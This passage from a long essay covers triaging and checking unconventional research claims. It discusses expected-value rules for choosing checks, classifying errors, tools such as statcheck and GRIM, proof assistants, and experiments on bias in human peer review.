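Impossibility results can also show that a paper doesn't need a full check. Aaronson spent four months proving a limit on how fast quantum computers can solve a certain problem, and later rejected papers that violated the limit without reading them. The equivalents in physics are well-tested laws, which leave more room for exceptions. Carroll gives the example of a paper that eliminates dark matter but seems to violate perturbation theory, the standard method for calculating how small irregularities in the universe grow. A cosmologist looks in the introduction for an explanation of why the usual result doesn't apply, and throws the paper away if there isn't one. Chatbots can write such an explanation too, so an AI reviewer should check whether it works, not only whether it exists.

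Other signs about content depend heavily on taste. Aaronson's sixth sign is the lack of a new idea, his seventh is a failure to build on earlier work, and his tenth is that the techniques seem "too wimpy" for the problem. A commenter on his post objected that the 2002 paper giving a fast test for prime numbers, which was correct, failed all three. Aaronson disagreed because he had seen a big new idea in it and a reason why nobody had tried the idea before. Both readings came after everyone knew the paper was right, so they don't show how a reviewer would have scored it in advance. Aaronson warns that a paper can fail these tests and be right, or pass all ten and be wrong.

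A formally verified proof can still fail to prove what its author claims. Under Fortnow's post, a commenter claimed to have proved that P and NP differ and to have verified the proof in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The commenter also said that ChatGPT had reviewed the work and flagged no logical errors. Another reader opened the code and found that the theorem named "P_not_equal_NP" proved only the statement "True". Someone then suggested having someone else formalize the statement and requiring the author to prove that version. Publication is also an imperfect sign that a claim deserves a full check. Caldwell's index subtracts 5 points for each refereed paper in a related area, but in 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published a paper on P versus NP that Aaronson called nonsense, indistinguishable from the attempts in his inbox.

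### When a check is worth its cost

Screening signs change the chance that a claim is right. To decide what to do with that chance, a reviewer also needs to know how much a right claim would be worth and how much a check costs. A simple rule is to check a claim if

chance of being right × value if right > cost of the check

Suppose, for illustration, that a right result is worth $100,000. A $2,000 check by a specialist is then worthwhile if the claim has at least a 2% chance of being right, and a $10 AI check is worthwhile if the chance is at least 1 in 10,000. The careless-looking outsider paper in the previous section started with about a 1 in 3,000 chance, so checking it has an expected value of about $33, which is enough to justify the AI check but not the specialist's.

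Typos don't change that decision. Without the penalty for carelessness, the paper would have a 1 in 1,000 chance and an expected value of $100, which still justifies only the AI check. A penalty that divides the odds by 3 changes the decision only for claims just above a threshold, those with a chance before the penalty of 0.01% to 0.03% for the AI check, or 2% to about 6% for the specialist. The 5% chance that experimentalmath.info allows an unlikely source is in the second range. A tidy paper with that chance would merit a specialist's time, but the penalty would lower a careless paper's chance to 1.7%, just below the 2% threshold. An AI check is the obvious way to settle such a case.

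Authors can't get a full check simply by making a bigger claim. A solution to P versus NP would earn a million-dollar prize, which lowers both thresholds by a factor of ten. But prizes and fame also attract wrong attempts, and Fortnow says the papers he receives never contain new insights into the problem.

The rule as stated leaves out what happens after the AI check. Of 10,000 claims that each have a 1 in 3,000 chance of being right, about three are right. If the AI passes 95% of right claims and 2% of wrong ones, as in the previous section, about three right claims and 200 wrong ones pass. A claim that passes therefore has only a 1.6% chance of being right, still below the 2% that justifies a specialist's time, so it needs a second, different check before it goes to a specialist.

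| Procedure for 10,000 claims | Papers a specialist reads | Total cost | Value of right results found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist reads everything | 10,000 | $20 million | $333,000 |
| One AI check, then specialist | 203 | $506,000 | $317,000 |
| Two independent AI checks, then specialist | 7 | $116,000 | $301,000 |
| Two AI checks that share a blind spot, then specialist | 105 | $312,000 | $301,000 |

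The table assumes that specialists make no mistakes. In the last row, half of the wrong claims that pass the first check have a flaw that the second can't detect, and the procedure's net value is slightly negative. Running the same model twice with the same prompt may well give a similar result. A better second check would test something different from the first. If the first looks for conflicts with known results, the second could recompute the central equation or run the author's code.

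Sometimes the author can supply the second check. Fortnow usually asks people who claim a fast algorithm for a hard problem to try it on public challenges, such as factoring the large numbers that protect RSA encryption. Failure wouldn't prove the claim false, since an algorithm can be fast in theory and too slow in practice, but success would be hard to ignore and Fortnow could confirm it in almost no time. He also suggests that authors ask an AI system for a critical review of their paper before they write to him.

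Repeated submissions weaken any such filter. If each revised version of a wrong paper has an independent 2% chance of passing, an author who submits 50 versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Limits on resubmission therefore make sense even when checks take little effort. Allender (2025) recalls in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem* that, as editor-in-chief of a computing journal, he had trouble finding referees for P versus NP papers and often reviewed them himself. His journal and two others from the same publisher now limit how often an author can submit such papers.

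### Ideas from unreliable people

Scott Alexander argues in *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out* (2019) that one good original idea should earn a thinker attention, however many bad ones come with it. He imagines a box that produces scientific hypotheses, half of them false and the other half true and as important as relativity. He thinks this box would be the most valuable object in the world, and that it would still be pretty good if only 0.1% of its hypotheses were true. Isaac Newton was a bit like that box, in that physicists used his theory of gravity and ignored his extensive work on Bible codes.

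Alexander applies the rule of weighing a claim's possible value against the effort of checking it, in a case where the value is very large and the check is fairly easy. But he accepts that ninety-nine stupid ideas from one person should make a reader less willing to examine the hundredth, and more suspicious of a hidden flaw if it looks good.

Anna Salamon used to make the same argument, and in a comment on the essay she explains why she came to regret it. She had encouraged people to keep listening to a man whose novel ideas she valued, although many had complained to her about his obviously fallacious arguments. She had overlooked that communities need to know which claims they can build on, and that they work this out partly by tracking whose reasoning is sound. She had also overlooked that a listener who only wants new ideas can still be misled, sometimes for a long time, by someone who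 lies or manipulates. A group that shares information about past dishonesty protects people better than each listener's own vigilance does. She has since revised her opinion of the man, and was unhappy that others had used her comment as a reason to avoid him.

Alexander mostly agreed with her. He had been thinking of books, and he accepted that in person, charisma is more powerful and people's filters are weaker. He also conceded that gullible readers can't identify themselves, so his advice would reach some people it would hurt, but he still thought the advice was worth publishing.

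Separating triage from verdicts resolves much of the disagreement. Alexander is mainly describing what to read, while Salamon's first point is about what a community should accept. A reviewer can check an unreliable author's tenth theory and still refuse to believe it until it passes. Her second point still holds, because the reviewer has to take some things on trust. It can verify algebra without trusting the author, but it usually can't verify that the author took the measurements in a table. Past fabrication is therefore a good reason to demand raw data, which makes the check more work. Past mistakes are a much weaker reason, and Salamon still thinks a few mistaken hypotheses shouldn't rule out an honest thinker.

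Graham (2021), in *Crazy New Ideas*, limits his defense of implausible ideas to those proposed by reasonable people with deep expertise. They know how implausible the idea sounds, so their willingness to propose it suggests that they know something others don't. Graham thinks that anyone who bet on all such ideas would come out ahead, though he restricts this claim mostly to mathematics, engineering and the hard sciences. He doesn't count successes and failures, so the claim is a conjecture from history, where successes are easier to remember.

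Graham's argument counts against most outsiders, since he takes an implausible idea from an average person as evidence of incompetence. But he allows expertise from another field to count, and a paper can show some of what he looks for. An outsider who accurately states the strongest objection to the claim, and says exactly which assumption fails, evidently knows how implausible the claim sounds. Carroll's cosmologist was looking for the same thing. If the reviewer still can't tell whether the author is competent, the reviewer can easily follow Graham's other advice and ask a question before declaring that the idea will never work.

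### Endorsement at arXiv

ArXiv screens submissions partly by whether someone will vouch for the author. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their own field. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, told reporters that the requirement was an attempt to curb fraudulent submissions, according to Library Learning Space (2026). For mathematicians, arXiv's page *Math Endorsement* describes an automatic route to endorsement, but it requires both an institutional address and an earlier paper that a co-author submitted, and someone working alone outside a university has neither.

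ArXiv asks endorsers to check that a paper suits the subject area, and to refuse if the author doesn't know the basic facts of the field or the work has no connection to current research. It doesn't expect them to read the paper in detail or verify that it is correct. The system takes little effort from arXiv, because endorsers and authors do the work. It is hard for an outsider, who has to find a willing specialist, often a stranger. ArXiv also tells authors not to email large numbers of potential endorsers at once.

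As a defence against mass-produced papers, the rule probably works better than a test of presentation, since a chatbot can't supply a colleague's endorsement. But it favours authors with connections, which outsiders lack whether they are right or wrong. ArXiv at least keeps triage separate from judging whether a paper is correct. Authors who fail to get an endorsement can still post the paper elsewhere or send it to a journal, as Yates did with his. An AI reviewer shouldn't treat a paper's absence from arXiv as a sign that someone found a mistake in it, since quite possibly nobody has read it.

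## Sorting errors by what depends on them

Nearly every paper contains mistakes, so an editor needs to know which of them affect the main claim. A reviewer can work that out in six steps:

1. State the main claim in one precise sentence.
2. List what the claim rests on, such as the measurements, calculations or lemmas (intermediate results in a proof) without which it would fail.
3. Correct each error, then redo every later step that used the wrong item.
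4. Compare the paper before and after the correction, and class the error as superficial, local or decisive.
5. Look at the small errors together, in case they have a common cause.
6. Report each error with its class and the reason for it.

The first step, writing down the claim, affects all the others. Suppose an outsider reports that humming for ten minutes a day improves memory. If the reviewer writes "humming affects the brain", hardly any error could damage the claim. If the reviewer writes "humming raises recall by exactly 12.4%", any rounding error in that figure would make the claim false. A fairer version would be "in this experiment, people who hummed daily for a month recalled significantly more words than people who didn't".

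### Mapping what supports the claim

For the second step, *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) gives a four-level formal model of a sound empirical paper. The *method* is the experimental setup, the *results* are what the author measured, the *conclusions* are what the author infers from the results, and the *findings* are the contributions the author claims based on the conclusions. A finding is sound only if all the conclusions under it are sound and together support it. A conclusion is sound only if the same is true of its results. A result is sound only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it. Failing any one of these conditions therefore makes the finding unsound.

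A paper's results can fail to support its conclusions even when every number is correct. Dycke and Gurevych built test papers with such faults and found that AI reviewers' reports didn't change significantly in response. One original paper reported that its system beat text-only systems and earlier speech models. The altered version reports that it beats "all existing models". The new sentence reads as smoothly as the old one, but the experiments don't support it.

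In the model, soundness and convincingness are independent. A famous author or a confident tone can make a paper more convincing without repairing any link. By the same reasoning, a misspelling can make a paper less convincing but no less sound. Dycke and Gurevych also point out that a reviewer needs background knowledge mainly to judge the method. The reviewer can mostly tell from the paper itself whether the results support the conclusions and whether the conclusions support the finding. An AI reviewer can therefore check those links even when the claim contradicts what it has read about the field.

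The model needs two adjustments for sorting errors. First, it assumes that every listed item is necessary, but an author may have run three experiments when any one would have been enough, so an error that ruins one of them is local. Second, it counts a whole paper as unsound if any finding is, which is too strict for judging the main claim. In *Yet more errors in papers*, Aaronson lists mistakes in his own publications and reports that they affected not the main results but only "bonus" results, which authors and reviewers had checked much less carefully. A reviewer who finds such an error should report that the bonus result is wrong and the main result stands.

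### A p-value that doesn't match its test

Suppose the humming study had 30 participants, 15 in each group, and the author compared the groups with a t-test. The statistic *t* measures the difference between the groups relative to the noise in the data. The number in brackets after it, here 28, is the degrees of freedom, which in this test is the number of participants minus the number of groups. Together, *t* and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value.

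If a paper reports t(28) = 2.20, p = .03, the p-value is slightly wrong. It should be about .036, so the author probably cut off the last digit instead of rounding. The result is still significant at the usual .05 threshold, so the error doesn't affect the claim.

If the paper reports t(28) = 1.90, p = .04, the correct p-value is about .07, which is not significant. A one-sided test, which halves the p-value, doesn't explain the mismatch, because it would give .034. If the claim rests on this test alone, the error is decisive, because the claim loses its only significant result. Humming may still improve memory, since .07 is only somewhat weaker evidence than .04.

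This assumes that the author reported *t* correctly. If the true value was 2.15 and the author mistyped it, then p = .04 is correct and the test still supports the claim. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of typing 1.203 for 12.03, which makes a correct p-value look badly wrong. The reviewer's report could say, "The p-value for t(28) = 1.90 is .07. Your main claim depends on this test, so please check the software output." A comment such as "the paper contains statistical errors" is less useful to the author and editor because it doesn't identify the test or the claim that depends on it.

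Nuijten and colleagues automated this comparison in statcheck. The program converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the American Psychological Association's format, recomputes each p-value and flags mismatches. It labels a mismatch "gross" if the printed and recomputed p-values fall on opposite sides of .05. It also allows for rounding. A printed *t* of 2.0 could have been rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, so with 28 degrees of freedom statcheck accepts "p < .05", although a *t* of exactly 2 gives a p-value of .055.

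"The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology (1985–2013)" reports the results of running statcheck, a program that recomputes p-values from the reported test statistics, on 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals. The program found readable results in 16,695 of them. Of these, 49.6% had at least one p-value that didn't match its test statistic, and 12.9% had at least one gross error, meaning the mismatch changed whether the result was statistically significant. The rates per p-value were lower, 9.7% and 1.4%, but a typical article reports about a dozen p-values. An outsider's paper with one wrong p-value is therefore no worse in this respect than about half of the articles checked. statcheck also doesn't distinguish a test of the main hypothesis from a minor check, such as whether participants followed the instructions, so someone still has to work out what depends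 on the number.

### False alarms and patterns

In 2016 a researcher in Tilburg posted statcheck reports on PubPeer, a site for public comments on published papers, including reports on two papers by the psychologist Thomas Schmidt. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, counted 4 real mistakes and 14 false alarms in one report, and 1 real mistake and 16 false alarms in the other. He had used a correction that raises the p-value when the data violate an assumption of the test, and had printed the original degrees of freedom, as was customary. statcheck flags results corrected and reported this way, but not results where the author wrongly left out the correction.

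The German Psychological Society (2016) asked that authors get a chance to check alleged errors before anyone flags them publicly. *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016) conceded that the program sometimes makes mistakes, and the project began rescanning the papers with a newer version.

The program's developers then tested it in *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They found that it caught at least 85.3% of inconsistent results and cleared at least 96% of consistent ones. Schmidt used their data to argue that it catches only 52% of inconsistent results, and that only 60% of its flags are right. These figures are compatible. Schmidt estimates that 56 of the 1,120 tests in the data were inconsistent, and he counts as missed any errors in the 435 tests that statcheck did not read.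 Among the tests it did read, it wrongly flagged only about 3% of the correct ones. But correct results are so much more common that this produced 19 false alarms, against 29 real errors caught. The rarity of errors makes a flag weaker evidence of an error, just as the rarity of right claims makes a pass weaker evidence that a claim is right.

Odd formatting can also hide an error from statcheck. In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) shows that the program skips a result if the numbers are separated by a semicolon or the degrees of freedom are in square brackets. His conclusion that nobody should use it to detect errors seems too strong. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* (2024) covers more than 7,000 articles and reports that inconsistencies fell considerably faster in two journals that adopted the program than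 in two similar journals that didn't. An AI reviewer can also avoid some of the problem by reading the numbers itself, whatever the punctuation, and passing them to code that computes the p-value. Before doing so, it should check the methods section for statistical corrections.

The fifth step, looking for patterns, helps show whether errors are random. If an author has misprinted ten p-values and all ten are too small, the slips probably aren't random. If each were equally likely to go either way, all ten would favour the author in only one of 1,024 such papers. Nuijten and colleagues found a mild version of this pattern across psychology, with gross errors in 1.56% of results reported as significant and 0.97% of those reported as nonsignificant. They suggest that authors may round down on purpose, or may not double-check results they like. In either case the reviewer should ask for the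 data. A pattern can also be evidence that an author did nothing wrong. Most of Schmidt's flagged p-values were larger than the ones statcheck calculated, which made his results look weaker, and a reader who noticed this could have guessed that he had applied a correction.

### An impossible average

Suppose 25 people rate a product with a whole number from 1 to 5, and a paper gives the mean as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44 and 87 gives 3.48, so no set of ratings gives 3.47. Brown and Heathers call this check GRIM, for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". In *The GRIM Test*, they examined 260 recent psychology articles and found means they could test in 71. Thirty-six of those 71 had at least one mean that appeared to be impossible, and 16 had several.

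An impossible mean can have quite different causes:

- The author mistyped 3.48. The error is local.
- Six people skipped the question, and 66/19 rounds to 3.47. The author should have reported the missing answers, but the error is probably local too. (Between one and five missing answers wouldn't explain it.)
- Each person's score is the average of three ratings. There are then 75 ratings, 260/75 rounds to 3.47, and the mean is correct.
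- Someone invented the number. If the claim depends on these data, this is decisive.

The reviewer can't distinguish these using only the mean, but can ask for the 25 answers, which fit in one spreadsheet column.

The third cause was at issue in a dispute over an unconventional claim, that men can process the smell of women's sexual arousal. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) recounts how a critic found several impossible means in the experiments. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those means possible. The number of ratings per score is one of five assumptions the commentary lists to verify before running the test. The others are that the raw data are whole numbers, the sample size is right, the number of decimals is known and the author rounded in the standard way.

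The test also weakens as samples grow. With 25 people, only 25 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible means, so an invented mean would pass about a quarter of the time. With 100 people or more, practically every mean passes.

A single failed check is weak evidence of fraud. The commentary describes a trial of relaxation for cancer patients that had 40 patients in each group and reported impossible means of 5.67 and 5.77. An author could get both by cutting off 5.675 and 5.775 after the second decimal. The journal later retracted the article, but after wider concerns about its data and p-values.

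### A step that nobody proved

Suppose a paper claims a fast method for finding one item among a million candidates. The proof uses *n* for the number of candidates on one page and *m* on the next. The error is superficial because using one letter throughout would not change any step of the proof.

The proof also states without justification that each round of the method eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so that 20 rounds are enough. If each round eliminates only a tenth of them, the method needs about 130 rounds, which is still fast, and the error is local. If each round eliminates only one candidate on some inputs, the method can need almost a million rounds, so the claim is wrong and the error is decisive.

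The reviewer should try to prove the bound and use a computer to search small inputs for a counterexample. A reviewer who finds neither a proof nor a counterexample should report that the claim depends on a bound the paper doesn't prove, rather than call the claim false. Mathematicians dismissed Kurt Heegner's proof for years over a gap that turned out to be minor.

Bianchi and colleagues give an example of an easily repaired gap. Their AI checker found a proof with a missing absolute value sign and an equation where the argument needed an inequality. The checker suggested a correction that, according to the human assessment, fixed the proof. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), a copy of a *Fortune* article, reports that the company Axiom Math found an assumption in Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem that Aumann had stated but never proved. The colleagues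 whom the Harvard economist Scott Kominers consulted presumed that Aumann knew this. "Broken" is a poor description of such a gap until someone has established whether the assumption holds.

### How often the theorem survives

The best-known figures on errors in published mathematics come from 84 reviews that the algebraist George Bergman wrote for *Mathematical Reviews*. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (2022), Lamport judged that 28 of them reported a serious error, but only 11 reported an incorrect result. In the other 17 papers, as far as the reviews show, the proof was wrong but the theorem may well be right. Lamport apologises in *Errors in Proofs* (2019) for having said in talks that about a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, when he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems. Bergman's reviews are a small, non-random sample from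 one field.

Anecdotes suggest a similar pattern. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* cites an estimate by Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, that most new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. It also recounts how Olga Taussky-Todd spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers for a collected edition. She repaired all of them without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that nobody could fix.

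In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) used an AI system to scan more than 65,000 mathematics papers on arXiv and reported error rates between 3.6% and 13.6%, depending on the field. These rates are lower than Lamport's figure of one third, but they count only errors the system detected.

Published theorems sometimes turn out to be false. Bernstein's *Proof errors* lists retractions from leading journals and a mistaken 2004 security proof for an encryption method that became an international standard and turned out to be open to practical attacks. Its newest entry, from October 2026, is a set of counterexamples by Axiom Math to more than 30 published claims about finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom Math (2026) reports that one published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important theorem in this area, uses a false assertion. The error invalidates that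 proof, but the theorem still stands because other proofs of it remain valid.

Professional mathematicians' theorems often survive a bad proof, perhaps because they usually have other reasons to believe what they are trying to prove, such as worked examples and related theorems. An outsider with an unconventional theorem can't count on this. When specialists think a claim is unlikely, the proof may be the only reason to believe it, and if the proof fails, the claim's probability returns to its base rate. Even if a conjecture is widely believed, that doesn't help the author much. If someone's proof that P and NP differ fails, most specialists will still believe that they differ, but the author's main claim, to have proved it, is wrong.

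### Recomputing, repeating and machine-checking

Three kinds of check give the same answer however well or badly a paper reads.

The first is recomputation, from the printed numbers or, better, from the author's data and code. This often isn't possible, and *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites studies showing that people can rarely regenerate published results in AI and computational science from the information provided. Recomputation also can't show that the data are real, because a language model with a calculator can easily invent numbers that agree with each other. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) points out that GRIM and statcheck were not designed for papers whose tables a language model may have written.

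Replication, which means repeating the study with new data, does test whether the effect is real, but a small replication can mislead. Suppose humming really improves memory by as much as the study with t(28) = 2.20 found. A replication with 30 new people would fail to reach significance more than 40% of the time, and one with 60 would fail about one time in seven. A reviewer who recommends a replication should therefore say how large it needs to be.

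For mathematics, the strictest check is a proof assistant such as Lean or Coq, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Someone first has to translate the theorem and its proof into the program's language, and AI agents now do much of that work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes one such project. MIP\* = RE is a 2020 result about what a verifier can establish by questioning players who share quantum entanglement. Whenever an argument in the original paper failed, the project recorded the paper's claim, why it failed, a proposed correction and the consequences for every result that depended on it. Human supervisors then decided whether to correct the paper or the translation. The main theorem needed a corrected condition, that a sampling parameter *k* be greater than zero. This error was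 local, and the agents completed the proof.

A proof checker can't determine whether the formal statement is the one the author claimed, as with the Coq theorem that proved only "True". According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an AI system called Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but in a weaker form than he had intended. Nobody noticed the mistranslation until the system found a trivial proof. *h1* (2026) describes a formal version of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous open problem. This version left out a standard condition that excludes certain badly behaved spaces, and someone disproved it in Lean without learning anything about the real conjecture.

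Such mistakes are common even in careful work. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated and reviewed 50 theorems from a leading mathematics journal, then had AI models audit the translations. The audits found mistakes in 11 of the translations. For another seven papers, they found that the published theorem itself was false as printed because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. A reviewer who treated any false statement as grounds for rejection would have rejected all seven papers.

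The reviewer often needs the author's help. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) keeps authors involved because a sentence in a paper can have several readings and a false statement can usually be repaired in many ways. An outsider may not know Lean, but the reviewer can describe the possible readings in ordinary language and ask which one they meant.

Proof checkers can also have bugs, and *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) notes that language models have found some that let defective proofs through. It still argues that mathematicians who report AI-generated proofs should supply a formal version, because it is easier to check than a long and unfamiliar argument. The reviewer can let the program check the individual steps and spend the time comparing the formal theorem, its definitions and its assumptions with the paper's claims.

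## How human reviewers treat unknown authors, poor English and planted errors

Human referees rarely sort a paper's errors this carefully, and researchers have run experiments on how they react since the 1970s. In most of these, different reviewers get the same research with one feature changed, such as the author's name, the English or the direction of the results. If the average verdict changes by more than chance would explain, that feature influenced the reviewers. The results are a baseline for judging an AI reviewer's biases.

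### How much reviewers disagree

Biases are hard to detect because reviewers disagree so much. The paired committees at NeurIPS agreed on only about half of their acceptances. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, so committees choosing at random would have agreed on about a quarter. The real committees were therefore only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The figure of one half is itself uncertain, because *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) cites an estimate that a repeat of the 2014 selection would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the same papers.

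Individual reviewers agree even less. In Tomkins and colleagues' data, two reviewers' scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.38, so one reviewer's score explained about 14% of the variation in the other's.

Reviewers seem to overestimate how much they agree with each other. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, collected 67 reviews of a psychology manuscript and asked the referees to predict how closely their recommendations would match, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They predicted 0.72 on average, but the actual figure was 0.30.

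One rejection is therefore weak evidence of either a bad paper or biased reviewers. Researchers need an experiment with many reviews to tell the two apart.

### Famous and unknown authors

The best-known experiment on author status, Peters and Ceci's *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982), used only 12 published articles, all by psychologists at prestigious American departments. Peters and Ceci replaced the names and institutions with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognised an article. The journals rejected eight of the nine articles that nobody recognised, often for "serious methodological flaws".

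The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't prove that the journals had originally accepted the articles for the names on them rather than the research. Nobody resubmitted similar articles under prestigious names, and the journals rejected about 80% of everything they received. If they had chosen by lottery at that rate, the chance of rejecting at least eight of the nine articles would have been 44%. If a previously accepted paper had an even chance of being accepted again, as at NeurIPS, the figure would be 2%. So the result is evidence of bias only if psychology referees in 1980 were reasonably consistent, and Mahoney's data suggest that they weren't.

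The study appeared with commentaries from many fields and started a dispute about the ethics of deceiving editors. In one reply, *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, Armstrong (1982) joked that Peters and Ceci did not know the "author's formula", a set of rules for getting published that Armstrong had drawn from a review of research on journals. Under this formula, authors should avoid important problems, surprising results, simple methods, full disclosure and clear writing, and should not challenge existing beliefs, so on this account an unknown name is only one of many things that can count against a paper.

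Tomkins and colleagues ran a much larger test at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly divided the reviewers into a single-blind pool, who could see who had written each paper, and a double-blind pool, who couldn't. Nearly all of the 500 papers got two reviews from each pool. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. These effects would raise a 20% chance of a favourable score to 29%, 28% and 34% respectively. The average score was about the same in both pools, so the names mostly shifted approval from some papers to others.

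The size of these effects is in doubt, however. Tomkins and colleagues used the scores from each paper's double-blind reviewers to allow for differences in quality. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, show that this method can produce false alarms. If papers from top companies really are better on average, two noisy scores capture only part of the difference. The single-blind reviewers have also read the papers and may respond to the rest, which is then counted as an effect of the company's name. Under plausible conditions, the test's false alarm rate can be 50% or more, although it is nominally 5%. Stelmakh and colleagues claim only that the test couldn't establish that the WSDM reviewers were biased, not that they were unbiased.

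Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided this problem by giving every reviewer the same finance paper, so quality couldn't differ. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, wrote it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. The experimenters invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it and received 534 reports. The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reviewers whose invitation named no author. Each of them then received a manuscript that named Smith, Inoua or neither.

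| Name on the manuscript | Reports | Recommended "reject" | Recommended "accept" or "minor revision" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inoua (little known) | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 102 | 23% | 59% |

Compared with no name, the little-known name doubled the odds of a "reject" and the laureate's name cut them by about two-thirds. The effects are large, and the samples are big enough to rule out chance. But the study tested only one paper, and the reviewers who saw no name were split almost evenly on it, which left plenty of room for a name to matter. It also used only one pair of names, which may suggest things other than fame. The reviewers knew that their reports would be part of a study, though not what it was about.

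The penalty for being unknown may also be smaller in practice. In ordinary single-blind review, the invitation often names the author, so people can decline because of it. Reviewers who accepted an invitation that named Inoua were milder than those who saw the name only on the manuscript. With these reviewers, Inoua's paper no longer did significantly worse than the anonymous version, though Smith's advantage remained.

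An author's institution may matter less than personal fame. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six disciplines to rate an abstract on a scale from 4 to 20. They attributed the same abstract to a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one or a less prestigious one abroad. Any effect on the average rating was probably smaller than 0.3 points. The raters had nothing at stake, though. They were also asked to read the abstract carefully, so the study couldn't detect readers who skip a paper because of where it comes from.

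*Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment on 530 conference submissions, found that ratings from single-blind and double-blind reviewers predicted eventual publication about equally well, and that neither predicted the quality of the talks. This counts against one possible defense of single-blind review, that names help reviewers make better predictions because good researchers tend to go on doing good research. In Huber and colleagues' experiment, the name even influenced whether reviewers thought the data supported the conclusions, which they could have judged from the manuscript.

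These experiments mostly compare eminent academics with ordinary ones, so they show little about outsiders. The closest evidence is a 1991 study by the economist Rebecca Blank, which randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues' summary, authors outside academia did better when reviewers knew who they were. Many of them presumably worked at central banks or government agencies, so this is weak evidence about someone like Yates. By contrast, *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of the articles where reviewers could see authors' names. But that study is observational, and those conferences may differ from double-blind ones in other ways.

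### Clumsy English

Reviewers who don't know an author's name can still see the author's English. Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, prepared four abstracts on speech and language research, each in standard and non-standard English. For example, "bilingual children" became "bilingual child". The scientific content was the same in both versions and still easy to understand. They asked scholars to rate the abstracts' scientific quality.

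The non-standard versions got lower ratings, but the p-value was .048, just under the usual .05 cutoff for significance. Only 37 people rated all four abstracts, and when Politzer-Ahles and colleagues excluded those who hadn't finished, the p-value rose to .18. Because of a survey error, two of the abstracts never appeared in non-standard English. Only one of the other two got clearly worse ratings in non-standard English. The researchers call their results inconclusive.

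A later experiment, *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), provides better evidence. It used 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand, most of whom weren't native English speakers. Professional editors spent about six hours on each paper. Thirty economists then judged ten papers each, five original and five edited, and nobody saw both versions of the same paper. The economists rated the edited papers 0.4 points higher on a 0 to 10 scale and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. Only six of the 30 guessed that the study was about writing.

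This effect probably isn't all prejudice. Besides correcting the English, the editors reorganised introductions and tried to make the papers easier to understand. The economists typically spent less than five minutes on a paper, and in that time a clearer introduction may well help a reader notice what is good about the research. A referee who spends a day on the paper might be influenced less. Feld and colleagues also cite a 1980 experiment by Armstrong, in which experts rated management papers lower after he made their conclusions easier to read. That study used four papers and changed one section of each, so Feld and colleagues' result deserves more weight.

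None of these experiments tested misspellings or wrong figure numbers on their own, so they don't show how much a human referee marks a paper down for a typo. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that confident wording affected AI reviewers more than native-sounding English did.

### Errors that reviewers miss

If referees noticed every serious error, their reactions to names and wording would matter less, because papers would pass or fail on the soundness of their arguments. In three experiments at medical journals, researchers planted errors in manuscripts to test whether referees would notice them.

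For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a report of a fictitious trial in which the drug propranolol relieved migraine, and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. They sent it to all the reviewers of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, and 203 returned a review.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
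| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |
| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
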